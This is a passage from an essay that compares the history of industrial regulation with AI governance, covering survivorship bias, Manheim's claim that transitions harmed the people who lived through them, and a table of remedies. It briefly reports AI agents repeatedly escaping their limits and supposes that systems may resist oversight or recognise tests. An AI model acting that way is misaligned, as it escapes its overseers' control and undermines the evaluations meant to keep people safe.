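The survivors would look back on 20 dangers and 20 escapes, just as they would if the risk had been 0.1 per cent each time. In 2010 the researchers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. If they are right, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is even weaker evidence of safety than the simple odds suggest.

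This bias is much smaller for most of the other cases. Acid gas in Lancashire could not have killed everyone who might have written its history, and the bias does not weaken the evidence from the boundary between Hamburg and Altona. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The bias affects estimates of how dangerous the world is more than it affects comparisons between remedies.

Writers also select cases in a more ordinary way, by choosing famous successes. Nielsen mentions asbestos and leaded petrol, whose inventors meant to help people and whose early critics had little influence. A list with more cases like these would make both inventors and regulators look worse. Writers leave out false alarms too, which makes worried people look wiser than they were. Crawford cites a British commentator who, in the 1820s, before any steam passenger service existed, hoped Parliament would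 limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

### Who pays for the transition

Makrehchi argues that no past transition was a true singularity, meaning a break so sharp that existing laws and institutions stopped working for good. Each became governable in time. But his examples include the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, so a transition can meet his standard even if many people die in it. He also grants that AI has "one-way doors", and proposes watching whether audits and incident reports reduce harm. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on this test. OpenAI's checks stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but its agents had repeatedly escaped their limits.

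In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, David Manheim (2026) accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies but draws a gloomier conclusion. He argues that the largest transitions harmed most of the people who lived through them, even though later generations gained. Farming fed more people but left them with worse diets, more disease and shorter lives for about ten thousand years. Industry made goods cheaper, but deaths in the growing towns rose in the mid-nineteenth century. He gives 2-to-1 odds that, even if superintelligence has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful on balance for some period before then.

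His evidence is thin, and he is open about it. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, iron, and a combined entry for electricity, telecommunications and computing. When he asked about their near-term effects, it listed only benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people immediately affected. He calls this a leading question, and he used the answer to it.

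Readers disputed several of the examples. One pointed out that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and child labour was normal long before factories, so industry may have continued some of these harms without causing them. The same reader thought electricity and the telephone had helped people almost as soon as they were connected. Manheim partly agreed about electricity, but insisted that the damage in early industrial areas was huge and well documented. Another reader claimed that industry had also made wars and genocides much worse. Others disputed this, citing the Thirty Years' War. There was also disagreement over whether the Taiping Rebellion, which killed 20 to 30 million people in China, supported the claim, since it involved some industrial weapons. A reader who defended farming because it allowed bigger families later withdrew the argument.

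The most useful challenge was that modern democracies, with better institutions, can perhaps handle AI better than earlier societies handled industry. Oil, for example, has ruined some poor countries but not Norway. Manheim replied that oil is a smaller part of Norway's economy, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation stopped the worst industrial abuses. The reader was not confident that institutions would be good enough for AI.

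Manheim's exceptions are vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which he thinks helped people almost immediately. He explains that some technologies do good directly, while those that change production or coordination initially give more power to people who already have it. AI could do both. A drug designed by AI would help patients, while a system that replaces workers might mainly help their employers.

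### Which remedies the objections weaken

| Objection | Effect on institutional remedies | Effect on technical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves too fast | Large where a law or treaty does not exist yet | Smaller, because AI can speed up research, but people may adopt the results slowly |
| The first failure may be final | Large for lawsuits, incident reports and resilience, smaller for permits and bans | Large for trial and error, smaller for theory |
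| The system may resist | Large where inspectors depend on AI or on what it reports | Large for any test the system can recognise |
| People study only survived dangers | Less reason for confidence | Less reason for confidence |

Permits and bans can both work before any harm occurs, but permits require more technical knowledge. An official who grants a permit for a superintelligence must be able to tell a safe one from a dangerous one, which MIRI says people cannot do. A ban on very large training runs requires only that inspectors find and measure them. So the more seriously someone takes irreversibility and resistance, the stronger the case for a ban, even though it is the cruder rule. A ban does the most harm if the danger turns out to be a false alarm.

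The speed objection also gives people a reason to slow AI down, since that would help research and legislation alike.

People who think the technique is missing say the comparison with guilds is about ignorance, because in 1810 there was no method for a guild to enforce. They would add that a guild could wait until trees died before acting, since trees grow back. People who stress institutions say the comparison is about power, because polluting trades often influenced the bodies meant to restrain them. On this reading, the White House accord looks more like a guild than like the Alkali Inspectorate, because the companies run their own controls and hire their own auditors.

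The soda industry needed new technology at one date and better institutions at another, and AI may need both at once. For sealing off risky tests and monitoring agents, AI's position is close to that of the British soda industry in 1850, when companies had adequate or nearly adequate techniques but used them too little. For aligning a superintelligence, it looks more like the industry's position in 1810, before such techniques existed. The soda-makers of Marseille moved from the earlier position to the later one because a minister threatened to shut them down, but they needed several attempts, and each failure led only to lost money and damaged crops.
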